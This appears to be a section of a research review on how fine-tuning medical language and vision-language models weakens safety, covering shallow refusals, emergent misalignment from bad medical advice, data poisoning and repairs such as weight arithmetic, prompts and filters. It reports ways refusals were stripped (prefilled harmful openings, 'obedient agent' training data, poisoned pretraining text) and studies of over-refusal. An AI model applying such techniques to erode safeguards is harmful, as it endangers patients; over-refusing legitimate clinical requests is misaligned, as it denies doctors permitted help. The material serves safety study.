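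A toy model shows how tuning can remove a language model's refusals without changing its caution. Let *a* be the language model's general readiness to answer, and *s* the caution that safety training added for harmful requests. The log-odds that it answers are *a* for a medical question and *a* − *s* for a harmful request.

| | Before tuning (*a* = 2, *s* = 6) | After tuning (*a* = 5, *s* = 6) |
|---|---|---|
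| Chance of answering a medical question | 88% | 99% |
| Loss on a medical question | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Chance of answering a harmful request | 2% | 27% |

Tuning raised *a* because that lowered the loss, and the model became more likely to answer any request. If the developers had paired each medical question with a harmful request and a refusal, raising *a* alone would have increased the combined loss from 0.15 to 0.32, and training could have reduced that loss by raising *s* as well.

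Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that tuning on harmless data can weaken safety in real models. They tuned two models on Alpaca and Dolly, collections of everyday instructions, then gave the models 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share of replies that got the worst score.

| Model | Tuning data | Before | After |
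|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The case in the last row is the closest to medical multimodal models. Qi and colleagues used LLaVA-Instruct, a set of conversations about ordinary pictures, to turn Llama into a model that accepts images. LLaVA-Med started from LLaVA, which was trained on the same kind of data. A medical multimodal model may therefore have lost some of its safety before its medical training began.

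Adding refusals to the fine-tuning data only partly solves the problem, which suggests that the missing term is not its only cause. When Qi and colleagues mixed 500 safety examples into Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. Using 1,000 examples did no better. They note that the original safety training used human feedback, which a few hundred sample refusals may not replace.

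### How far the weights move

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that training settings explain much of the safety lost in fine-tuning. After they tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the Dolly dataset in the standard way, it complied with 16.0% of harmful prompts. They then adjusted the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, and the number of examples used in each step. Compliance with harmful prompts fell to 4.6%, and the model's instruction-following score rose slightly.

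Kim and colleagues also added random noise to a model's weights. Safety disappeared at a noise level that reduced general usefulness only slightly. Large training steps may therefore make a model unsafe while its scores on the new task still look good. But their main measure counts a reply as safe if it contains a stock refusal phrase. The better settings also lowered the model's score on harmless prompts from 80.5 to 74.8, so some of the apparent safety may have been over-refusal.

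The choice of data also mattered. Tuning on Orca, a third set of general instructions, left Llama complying with at most 0.2% of harmful prompts. Unless Orca contains refusals, its training loss didn't reward refusing any more than Dolly's did, so forgetting alone can't explain why the results differed. Kim and colleagues found that Orca resembled safety data more than the other two sets did, but the similarity was only 0.013 on a scale where 1 means identical.

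Careful settings may not remove the problem entirely. In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue mathematically that some trade-off between safety and new skill is unavoidable, and that its size depends partly on how similar the data are. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracked models' weights during tuning on harmless data and found that the weights drifted steadily in an unsafe direction, which random noise would not cause.

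"Forgetting" may also be too strong a word. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* concludes that tuning shifts safety behaviour to less influential parts of the model without erasing it. In the toy model, too, *s* was still 6 after tuning. If the paper's conclusion is right, developers may be able to recover the behaviour without repeating the safety training.

Small differences between these studies mean little. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) notes that researchers usually run each experiment once, with one set of training settings, and that different automated judges can disagree about the same reply.

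### Refusals that are only a few words deep

A few training steps can undo months of safety work, perhaps because that work changed so little. The probability of a harmful reply is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest given that opening:

*p*(reply) = *p*(opening) × *p*(rest | opening)

Safety training can make a harmful reply very unlikely by reducing only the probability of its opening words. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that developers' safety training had mostly worked this way. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its replies to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The pretrained Llama, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the same instructions. When Qi and colleagues started the pretrained model's replies with "I apologize,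 but I cannot", its rate of harmful replies fell to 2.1%.

Conversely, when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained model went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time.

Medical tuning may be especially likely to disrupt the opening words of a refusal. Answers to questions about scans tend to begin with "Yes", "No" or "The image shows", and training on thousands of them changes the model's probabilities at the point where a refusal would start.

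Qi and colleagues tested this cause directly, but on text-only, non-medical data. Ordinary tuning to summarise conversations raised Llama's rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 23.4%. They then repeated the tuning with a penalty that mainly kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to the original model's. This time the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the quality of the summaries barely changed. Since the tuning could still change most of each summary, the rise in harmful replies must have come largely from changes to the opening words.

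Shallow safety training makes a refusal easy to overwrite, but whether tuning overwrites it depends on the model and the data. Gemma 7B also relied on a stock opening, "I am unable", in 96.7% of cases, yet tuning it on the same summarising data, with no special protection, raised its rate of harmful replies only from 1.8% to 2.0%.

Both models are now old, but the weakness remains. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that trains in stages. The staged version suppressed the text between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe reply 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO did.

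This cause also does little to explain Shen and colleagues' contradiction cases, in which the tuned Qwen3-8B dropped correct findings when a patient disputed them. The model had no harmful request to refuse in those cases, so losing "I cannot" wouldn't explain the change.

### Learning always to answer

The form of the training answers may matter as much as their content, because even correct labels can teach a model not to express uncertainty. Suppose a dataset includes 100 films too blurred to read, correctly labelled from later CT scans, with 60 "yes" and 40 "no". The tuning loss is lowest when the model gives "yes" a probability of 60%, "no" 40% and "I can't tell" zero. If the model then picks its likeliest answer, it will say "yes" to every such film without expressing doubt.

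The same habit could weaken refusals. In a 2023 study, Qi and colleagues wrote ten training examples with no harmful content, in which the model calls itself an "absolutely obedient agent" and agrees to requests. Training on these examples raised the rate of harmful replies by up to 87.3 percentage points in GPT-3.5 Turbo and up to 72.1 in Llama.

Training a model to promise obedience is an extreme case, because medical answers make no such promise. The test also addressed the model as an obedient agent, using the same words as the training examples. When Kim and colleagues trained Llama on this kind of data, better training settings cut its compliance with harmful prompts from 45.8% to zero. Training a model to agree seems to do the most damage when it also changes the weights a lot.

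*Instruction-Free Tuning of Large Vision Language Models for Medical Instruction Following* (2026) provides the closest evidence from medical images. When training paired one style of answer with a wide range of instructions, the model became much worse at following instructions. A model with this fault might ignore a hospital's instruction to answer only when a film is readable. The paper did not test whether the model admitted uncertainty, and no other experiment seems to have tested this directly.

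The habit of declining to answer may also depend on the format of the question. In McLaughlin and colleagues' tests, MedGemma could still decline, since it refused to answer one pneumonia question on any film. But it almost never refused when they told it to answer in one word, a short format like that of many benchmarks.

### Bad medical advice and emergent misalignment

One surprising cause is wrong data. In early 2025, researchers found that GPT-4o, after being trained to write insecure code, gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task to unrelated ones "emergent misalignment".

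*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested whether bad medical advice has the same effect. GPT-4o wrote 6,000 health questions and three answers to each: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. The obviously wrong answers could be absurd, such as advice never to see a doctor, while the subtly wrong ones contained more technical detail. Wang and colleagues trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then asked each copy 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They counted answers that showed malice or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

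Training on either set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, and the subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment on average across the subjects tested. Training on the correct answers did not cause misalignment. A version of GPT-4o without safety training gave much the same results, so emergent misalignment can't be just the loss of learned refusals. But about ten of the 44 questions concerned health, so the total score partly reflects bad advice on the subject the model was trained on.

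Wang and colleagues explain the effect through personas. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many characters, including people who give reckless advice. Tuning on wrong answers makes such a character more useful for predicting the next word, so the model also picks up the character's other habits. They found a pattern of internal activity linked to toxic characters that grew stronger in the misaligned models. Adding this pattern to the original GPT-4o's activity made it misbehave too. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced similar patterns in four open models to web texts about villains and domination.

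Turner and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment in much smaller models, using training data that included bad medical advice. Wang and colleagues report that a model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, and with a low-rank correction of rank 1, the smallest possible.

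Later work has confirmed the medical result. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), a model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to questions outside medicine 26.8% of the time. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on reckless medical advice, and all 12 became misaligned. Training on insecure code caused misalignment in only 28% of their runs.

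Stopping training early usually prevented misalignment in models trained on code, because they learned the task first. This didn't work with medical advice, where misalignment appeared when the models had learned on average only 39% of the task. None could learn 90% of it and stay aligned. Some of the misalignment Schreiber and Goldstein measured was the trained behaviour itself, because their test includes questions about human safety, and reckless medical advice is directly relevant to those. Only seven of the 12 models also became less truthful on a general test.

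Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that models that misbehave at similar overall rates can do so in very different ways. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that small features of the training data have a large influence. In its experiments, a difference in length between the good and bad examples largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once.

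### When only some of the data are wrong

Real medical datasets are mostly correct, so it matters how many errors are enough to cause misalignment. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and subtly wrong health answers, mild misalignment appeared once 25% were wrong. At 5%, the model's answers still looked normal, but the internal pattern linked to toxic characters had already strengthened.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, also tuned GPT-4o on partly wrong health data. They write in the abstract that performance in the subject suffers badly when 10% to 25% of the data is wrong, but in the results they call the effect insignificant. They describe their graphs as showing noticeable moral misalignment only when more than 75% of the data is wrong, far above OpenAI's threshold. Their study is too inconsistent to settle the matter.

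The percentage of bad data may be the wrong measure, because some errors do more harm than others. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) trained models on different selections of 5% of a set of bad examples. One selection produced a misalignment rate of up to 60%, and another only 20%. Adding good data doesn't necessarily cancel the effect of the bad data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that misalignment remained when ordinary conversations were added to bad medical advice.

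The best evidence involving images comes from outside medicine. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained the chat version of Gemma 3 4B on photographs of faces paired with racist answers. They then asked it about unrelated pictures and scored the worst of three replies from 0 (harmless) to 100.

| Form of tuning | Score on text questions | Score on questions with images |
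|---|---|---|
| Low-rank adaptation, rank 8 | 1.2 | 39.1 |
| Low-rank adaptation, rank 128 | 41.2 | 70.7 |

The rank-8 model would have passed a text-only safety test. If medical tuning works the same way, text-only studies of medical models may understate the risk for models that read scans. Gulati and Raval also report that replacing 10% of harmless data with racist answers raised the image score from 1.4 to 39.1. But the rank-8 model, which was trained only on harmful data, has the same score and margin of error, so one of the two results may be a copying mistake.

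Misinformation can also enter earlier, during pretraining. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a study in *Nature Medicine*, simulated an attack on The Pile, a widely used public training dataset. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens with medical misinformation made the resulting models more likely to give harmful medical answers. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that the corrupted models still performed well despite their errors, so tests may not reveal the problem.

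This figure is compatible with OpenAI's 25% because the *Nature Medicine* study measured whether models repeated medical falsehoods, while Wang and colleagues measured whether models gave malicious answers on other subjects. The attack also targeted specific medical topics, so false text made up a much larger share of the training text on those topics than of the training data as a whole.

Ordinary mistakes in medical image data, such as training answers that describe things the images don't show, could teach a model to invent findings. Some of LLaVA-Med's training answers may have this flaw. Invented findings are dangerous, but answers like these don't contain reckless advice, and there is no good evidence that they cause emergent misalignment.

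### Which cause fits ordinary medical tuning

The best explanation for lost refusals is that tuning changes the weights without any constraint to preserve safety behaviour, and that the opening words of a refusal are lost first. This can happen even when all the training data is correct. The explanation is also consistent with large differences between medical models, because developers use different data and settings. It can't apply to a model that never had safety training, which may be true of UltraMedical.

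A learned habit of always answering is the most plausible reason for hidden uncertainty, though it has the least direct evidence. Emergent misalignment is the least likely explanation for models tuned on mostly correct data, since training on correct health answers didn't cause it in OpenAI's experiment. But MedHarm and similar tests contain only harmful questions, so they can't show whether a model gives malicious advice in response to innocent ones.

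One experiment could separate the causes. Researchers would take a safety-trained multimodal model, tune it on a standard set of medical images and questions, and then repeat the tuning with one change at a time:

| Change to the tuning | Result that would support the cause |
|---|---|
| Smaller training steps, continued until medical accuracy is the same | Drift: the model refuses more harmful requests |
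| A penalty on changes to the first five tokens, compared with an equal penalty on later ones | Shallow safety: only the first penalty preserves refusals |
| "The image does not settle this" as the answer for unreadable films | Answer style: the model admits doubt on new poor films and refuses more harmful requests |
| Specialists correct the wrong answers | Wrong data: the model misbehaves less on unrelated questions |

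They would also need a version tuned on ordinary photographs, with questions and answers in the same format. If that version lost as much safety, the medical content would not be the cause. The tests should include harmful requests with and without images. Each version also needs several training runs, because in Schreiber and Goldstein's code experiments, the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model became clearly misaligned in one run but not in another that differed only in its random starting point.

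## Can safety be kept or restored without losing clinical skill?

Developers can try to keep or restore a medical model's safety by changing the training data, the finished weights, or the prompt, or by adding a separate filter that screens requests before they reach the model. Any of these methods can make a model look safe simply by making it refuse more. A useful test therefore has to measure medical accuracy and over-refusal (refusing legitimate requests) as well as unsafe answers.

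### Safety examples in the training data

If medical training data do nothing to maintain a model's refusal of harmful requests, the obvious remedy is to add such requests with safe replies. Han and colleagues tested this in 2024 on three text-only medical models. They trained each model on 1,800 safety examples, half from MedSafetyBench, their collection of harmful medical requests, and half from an existing general collection. Each MedSafetyBench example paired a request with a refusal and a short reason. The table gives average harmfulness scores, where 1 is full refusal and 5 is full compliance.

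| Model | General requests, before | After | Medical requests written by GPT-4, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedAlpaca 7B | 3.59 | 1.04 | 2.67 | 1.04 |
| MedAlpaca 13B | 3.37 | 1.04 | 2.73 | 1.01 |
| Meditron 7B | 2.87 | 1.04 | 2.98 | 1.04 |

None of the models lost accuracy on four sets of medical questions. Training on the general examples alone also made the models safer on medical requests, and the medical examples improved safety on general requests.

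As far as Han and colleagues knew, none of these models had safety training to begin with. The study therefore shows that developers can add refusals with little effort, which is easier than preserving them through medical tuning. The test requests came from the same sources as the training examples, and Han and colleagues did not test whether the models refused harmless requests. Good exam scores don't rule out over-refusal, because a model can refuse open questions and still choose the right answers to multiple-choice ones.

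The order of training may matter. Han and colleagues trained on safety examples alone, as the last step. Mixing those examples into other data may work less well, as Qi and colleagues found with GPT-3.5 Turbo. If a hospital later tunes a repaired model on its own records, the model may again lose some of its refusals.

Garcia-Gasulla, Bayarri-Planas and colleagues (2025) describe a fuller approach for text-only models in *The Aloe Family Recipe for Open and Specialized Healthcare LLMs*. Their training set has roughly 1.6 million medical samples and 400,000 general ones, which they included to limit catastrophic forgetting. After this training, they merge the weights of several models with similar architectures. Finally, they use DPO to favour safe answers, including answers to requests designed to trick the model.

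Aloe's developers report that this significantly improves safety, but other researchers' test results were less favourable. In MedHarm, Aloe's Llama version was safer than its pretrained starting model but much less safe than Llama's Instruct version. In the hospital robot study, Aloe's 7-billion-parameter Qwen version was among the 17 models that broke medical ethics in more than 80% of their responses to harmful instructions.

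A developer's statement that a model has had safety alignment is therefore weak evidence of how the model will behave. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues list OpenBioLLM and UltraMedical as safety-aligned as well, yet both did badly in MedHarm.

### Data that clinicians have checked

The strongest results for this remedy come from Ding, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SafeMed-R1*. They started with Qwen3-32B, a text-only general model that already had safety training, and added safety data to both stages of its medical tuning.

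For the first stage, 160 physicians from 14 specialties spent two months checking exam questions and the written reasoning behind each answer. They scored the reasoning on five criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, and kept 311,088 of 362,130 candidates. Each item's scores and edits are recorded so that an auditor can trace what the physicians approved. Ding and colleagues added examples covering 11 areas of medical ethics and nine of clinical safety. In the second stage, they used reinforcement learning on about 10,000 hostile or risky requests, rewarding replies that met ethical criteria.

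| | Qwen3-32B | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese medical exams, average accuracy | 77.7% | 78.3% | 79.6% |
| MedSafetyBench harmfulness (lower is safer) | 1.33 | 1.18 | 1.10 |
| The developers' safety test | 65.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 |
| The developers' ethics test | 64.7 | 80.0 | 80.7 |

Medical accuracy and safety rose together, which is good evidence that developers don't have to give up one for the other. Most of the safety gain came from the first stage of training. The published safety and ethics scores are all multiples of two-thirds of a point, which suggests each test has 150 questions. If so, reinforcement learning added four correct answers on safety and one on ethics.

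The gains on those two tests probably overstate the improvement, because the tests cover the same nine and 11 areas as the training data. MedSafetyBench is more independent, but Qwen3-32B already did well on it, so there was little to repair. Ding and colleagues also did not train a version on the unchecked questions, so it is unclear how much the physicians' work added, especially since 81% of the items needed no edits.

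A panel of two senior clinicians and a pharmacist also compared SafeMed-R1 with junior doctors on 30 invented cases, each containing a trap such as a wrong dose. The panel found no significant difference in medical correctness but rated SafeMed-R1 higher on medication safety, with a median of 5 out of 5 compared with the doctors' 4. The comparison left out Qwen3-32B, so it doesn't show that the extra training caused the higher rating. Ding and colleagues designed the reinforcement learning to encourage conservative behaviour, but they don't report how often the model refuses harmless questions.

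### Changing the weights afterwards

A hospital that downloads a finished medical model usually can't change its training data. In *The Forgotten Shield*, Zhao, Mou and colleagues (2026) instead repair the weights of models that read images. Their main example is Lingshu-7B, which was tuned from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They report that Lingshu scored lower than Qwen on both general and medical safety, which is direct evidence that medical tuning can weaken safety in multimodal models.

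The method treats a model's weights as one long list of numbers and the difference between two models as a direction in which those numbers can move:

1. Subtract Qwen's weights from Lingshu's. The result is the medical vector, *m*, which records everything that medical tuning changed.
2. Subtract the weights of a deliberately unsafe version of Qwen from those of the ordinary one. The result is the safety vector, *s*, which points from unsafe towards safe.
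3. Remove the part of the safety vector that runs along the medical one: *s*′ = *s* − [(*s*·*m*) / (*m*·*m*)] *m*.
4. Scale *s*′ and *m* to length one, then add some amount of each to Qwen's weights.
5. Search for the best two amounts. The program tries a batch of mixes, scores each one on medical accuracy and safety, and draws the next batch from around the best.

Suppose a model had only two weights, with a safety vector *s* = (3, 4) and a medical vector *m* = (2, 0). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives *s*·*m* = 6 and *m*·*m* = 4, so the overlap is 6/4 = 1.5 times *m*, or (3, 0). Subtracting this from *s* leaves (0, 4). Adding any multiple of this remainder to the model leaves the first weight unchanged, which is the only weight that medical tuning changed.

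The weights separate more cleanly than the model's behaviour does. The second weight might still affect diagnosis, even though medical tuning never changed it, and the discarded (3, 0) might have contributed to safety, so the method needs the search in step 5.

Zhao and colleagues compared their method with merging whole models and with RESTA, which adds a ready-made safety vector. They also tried a version of their method that searches for separate amounts for each layer of the model. The first row shows the share of MedSafetyBench requests that got a safe reply, and the other rows show accuracy.

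| Lingshu-7B | Original | Merging | RESTA | Two amounts | Separate amounts per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedSafetyBench | 60% | 72% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| US licensing exam | 63.5% | 62.7% | 58.5% | 62.2% | 64.2% |
| Chinese licensing exam | 75.1% | 76.0% | 32.1% | 74.6% | 73.6% |
| VQA-RAD (radiology images) | 67.4% | 62.5% | 61.4% | 66.3% | 58.1% |
| Average of eight medical tests | 61.6% | 59.1% | 48.0% | 60.6% | 59.2% |

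At two amounts, the repair made unsafe replies much rarer and lowered medical accuracy by about one point. HuatuoGPT-Vision, the other model in the study, improved from 48% to 98% on MedSafetyBench and lost about two points on VQA-RAD. The repaired models were also far better than the originals at resisting harmful requests that used images.

RESTA made Lingshu safer still but greatly weakened its clinical skill. Lingshu's score dropped most on the Chinese medical licensing exam and by only five points on the American one.

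Zhao and colleagues recommend separate amounts per layer where safety is paramount. That advice is doubtful for a model that reads scans, because the version with separate amounts lost nine points on VQA-RAD, the only one of the eight medical tests that uses images. The loss barely shows in the average over all eight tests.

The search was mainly useful for finding a mix that kept the medical knowledge, since random mixes already scored well on safety. Three random mixes from its first round averaged 90% on MedSafetyBench, slightly more than the mix the search finally chose. But they averaged only 44% on the Chinese licensing exam, and their exam scores varied very widely.

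Zhao and colleagues don't report how often the repaired models refused legitimate requests, and over-refusal is a plausible risk. The method adds the safety vector to Qwen, which still has its safety training, so the result could be more cautious than Qwen itself. The search rewarded accuracy and safe replies but had no separate penalty for over-refusal. The exam results show that the models don't refuse everything, but multiple-choice questions seldom resemble the requests that a cautious model is likely to refuse wrongly, such as a toxicologist's question about a lethal dose.

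RESTA's low score on CARES may be a symptom of over-refusal. CARES is a medical test with four levels of harmfulness that is also meant to reveal over-refusal. RESTA scored only 74% on it, but between 99% and 100% on almost every other safety test. If one of the four levels consists of requests that a model ought to answer, a model that refused everything would score about 75%. The two-amount repair also scored 74%, up from 66% for the original Lingshu. Zhao and colleagues don't break the CARES scores down by level, so this explanation remains a guess.

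Zhao and colleagues tested the method only on models with 7 billion parameters and did not check whether it affects fairness between patient groups. The method also requires an unsafe copy of the starting model, which developers would have to keep secure.

### Instructions at the time of use

Changing the prompt takes fewer resources than changing the weights, and a hospital can undo it at once. *Enhancing the Safety of Medical Vision-Language Models by Synthetic Demonstrations* (Xue, Abbasi-Asl and Pedarsani, 2026) tests this approach on two versions of LLaVA-Med by placing example exchanges before each question. In each example, someone makes a harmful request about a type of scan, such as how to exaggerate an injury for money, and the reply is a refusal with a reason. Language models wrote the examples, so the method needed no clinicians.

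The test used 660 medical images, each with harmful and legitimate questions.

| Refusal examples in the prompt | LLaVA-Med 1: harmful requests answered | LLaVA-Med 1: legitimate requests refused | LLaVA-Med 1.5: harmful requests answered | LLaVA-Med 1.5: legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 2.1% | 61.5% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 17.9% | 30.6% | 44.8% | 4.4% |
| 4 | 13.4% | 22.8% | 42.6% | 4.6% |
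| 8 | 21.3% | 12.8% | 45.1% | 4.7% |
| 16 | 32.6% | 6.3% | 47.3% | 4.7% |

With two examples, the older model stopped answering most harmful requests but also refused nearly a third of the legitimate ones. The newer model refused hardly any additional requests, but it still answered more than 40% of the harmful ones however many examples it received.

Xue and colleagues conclude that more examples relieve over-refusal. But when the older model was given 16 examples instead of four, its refusals of legitimate requests fell by about 16 points while its answers to harmful ones rose by 19. The model may simply have followed the examples less closely as the prompt grew.

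Mixing the refusals with examples of helpful answers to ordinary questions allowed a trade-off between unsafe answers and over-refusal. The order of the examples had a large effect. Putting the refusals last gave the strongest protection and the most over-refusal, while putting the helpful answers last left the model almost as unsafe as before. Shuffling them gave results in between. A model this sensitive to the order of its examples might also change its behaviour when a doctor adds a long patient history to the prompt.

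Xue and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a word such as "sorry" or "illegal". This method would count a reply that apologised and then gave the harmful instructions as a refusal, and would miss safe replies that used none of the listed words. They checked whether the model answered legitimate questions but not whether its answers were right, so the effect on clinical skill is unknown.

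Nakao and Takemoto tried an even simpler method in the text-only hospital robot study. They placed a reminder to be a responsible AI before the robot's instructions and another after each request. They tested this on the 17 models that had violated medical ethics most often. The average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%, and no model's rate fell below 71.9%.

The reminder changed over-refusal only modestly for most models, but MedGemma 4B went from refusing 7.0% of harmless instructions to refusing 96.3%. A robot running it would have refused nearly every proper request from a nurse. MedGemma also still broke medical ethics in at least 71.9% of its responses to harmful instructions, because that was the lowest rate among all the models. A hospital that adds a sensible-looking sentence to a prompt therefore needs to retest the model on both harmless and harmful requests.

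### Filters outside the model

A filter is a separate program, often a small language model, that classifies each request as safe or unsafe. If a request is classified as unsafe, the user gets a standard refusal and the medical model never receives the request. The filter doesn't change the medical model's weights or prompt, so the model answers the requests that get through as accurately as before.

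Li and colleagues tested four filters on MedHarm's 1,100 dangerous queries and on 1,000 ordinary questions from the MedQA exam set. All the queries and questions were text-only.

| Filter | Harmful queries blocked | Ordinary questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 98.6% | 7.4% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 98.5% | 5.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 3.8% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 46.0% | 0.2% |

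These figures are approximate because the paper's appendix gives different ones. There, the rate of wrongly blocked questions is 6.4% for Llama Guard and only 1.3% for ShieldGemma.

Even the lower false-positive rate for Llama Guard, 6.4%, would be a serious problem in a hospital, where harmful requests are presumably rare. If 100 of every 100,000 questions were harmful, Llama Guard would catch about 99 of them but also block nearly 6,400 legitimate ones. Doctors who met that many pointless refusals would probably stop using the system or learn to word their questions to get past the filter.

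Exam questions may also understate the problem, because few of them sound dangerous. The published examples of wrongly blocked questions come from fields where doctors must discuss danger openly. One asks which drugs relieve severe breathlessness in dying patients and how to monitor them. Another asks how intensive-care staff can keep sedatives from slowing a patient's breathing too much.

Whether a filter is worth this drawback depends on the model it is added to. On MedHarm's queries, Llama Guard cut OpenBioLLM's rate of unsafe answers from 61.8% to 0.1%, preventing almost 680 unsafe answers. It cut Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's rate from 1.6% to 0.1%, preventing about 17.

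With Llama Guard, Llama's score for safe helpfulness, which measures safe and informative guidance, also fell from 96.2% to 1.3%, because the standard refusal contains no guidance and scores zero. The remaining 1.3% presumably came from the 15 harmful queries that the filter missed.

OpenAI's moderation service did no better with this model. It left the unsafe rate at 1.6% and cut safe helpfulness to 50.8%, so it mostly blocked queries that Llama would have handled well by itself.

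These losses occur because the filter discards the question. A hospital could instead use the filter to send suspicious requests to a more careful model, or to add an instruction to give only safe guidance. It could also check the medical model's answer instead of the question, which would let Llama's good replies through. Li and colleagues tested only filters that block questions.

### What a refusal should contain

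Nakao and Takemoto found that over-refusal did not automatically rise with safety overall, but the two were strongly linked within some model families. Among the seven Claude models, those that broke medical ethics less often tended to refuse more harmless instructions (a rank correlation of −0.89), and the seven Gemini models showed a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of the harmless instructions.

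None of the studies of these remedies reports everything needed to judge whether a model has become safer without becoming less useful:

| Study | Unsafe answers | Medical accuracy | Over-refusal | Helpfulness of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |
| Ding and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Not reported | Two examples |
| Zhao and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |
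| Xue and colleagues | Yes | Not reported | Yes | Not reported |
| Nakao and Takemoto | Yes | Not reported | Yes | Not reported |
| Li and colleagues (filters) | Yes | Not reported | Yes | Yes |

None of the studies checked both medical accuracy and over-refusal. Those that retrained or repaired models left out over-refusal, and those that tested prompts and filters left out medical accuracy. SafeMed-R1 and *The Forgotten Shield* provide the best evidence that safety and skill can coexist, but without a test of over-refusal they don't show whether doctors would find the safer models harder to use.

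The last column matters because refusing to answer can also affect a patient's health. Someone who asks how much of a drug is fatal may be a student, may be planning an overdose, or may have taken one an hour ago. A standard refusal gives the last person no help when the right advice could save their life. A doctor would decline to discuss fatal doses, ask whether the person had taken anything, and send them to emergency care.

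A clinically acceptable refusal must withhold the dangerous detail throughout the reply and should withhold nothing else. For example, a model can respond to a question about sedatives and breathing with safe, useful information about monitoring, even if the person's reason for asking is unclear.

A model that declines a request should say what it is declining and why. Under Li and colleagues' scoring rules, a bare "I cannot help" earns only half marks for adequacy. Given a reason, a toxicologist can explain a legitimate purpose or look for the answer elsewhere. A stated purpose isn't enough to show that a request is safe, though, because roughly 40% of MedHarm's harmful queries have a professional or forensic framing.

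The reply should then address the medical need behind the request and suggest a next step that matches the urgency of the situation. One of SafeMed-R1's published replies does most of this. A patient asks for a plan to treat a metabolic disorder with extreme fasting and alternative remedies. The model declines, explains that the plan could cause malnutrition and worsen chronic disease, and suggests a balanced diet, lifestyle changes and a visit to a health professional.

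A model that reads scans must also report true findings when it refuses a request, which text-only tests don't cover. Suppose the clinic that told the sixty-year-old man his lungs were clear re-examines his film and notices a faint opacity. A doctor there asks the model for a new report that mentions the opacity but carries last week's date. A good reply would be, "I can't backdate a report, because the record has to show what the clinic told the patient at the time. The film does show a faint opacity in the right lower lung. He may have untreated pneumonia, so someone should contact him today. I can draft an addendum dated today and a report of the error." A filter that blocked the request would prevent the fraud, but the model would never read the film, and the man might go on believing his lungs were clear.

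## What evidence would show that a model is fit for clinical use?

Researchers on all sides of the debate over medical fine-tuning agree that exam scores don't show whether a model is ready for patients, but they differ on what to measure instead. HealthBench scores written replies against doctors' criteria, AI-MASLD tests models on patient accounts that are harder to follow, and image-swap tests check whether the answer depends on the scan. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* reports a swap test in which four systems that did use the X-ray still repeated about half of their originally correct answers after it was replaced with one showing the opposite. Other tests come closer to practice by weighing the harm an error could do, using poor images, or giving the model to working doctors.

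### Counting harm instead of errors

In an invented example, two models read the same 1,000 chest X-rays, 100 of which show pneumonia. A missed pneumonia counts as nine times as harmful as a false alarm.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed pneumonias | 30 | 5 |
| False alarms | 20 | 75 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 92% |
| Total harm | 30 × 9 + 20 = 290 | 5 × 9 + 75 = 120 |

Model A is more accurate but causes more than twice as much harm. The exact weight given to a missed pneumonia hardly affects which model is more harmful, because Model A causes more harm whenever a missed pneumonia is more than 2.2 times as harmful as a false alarm.

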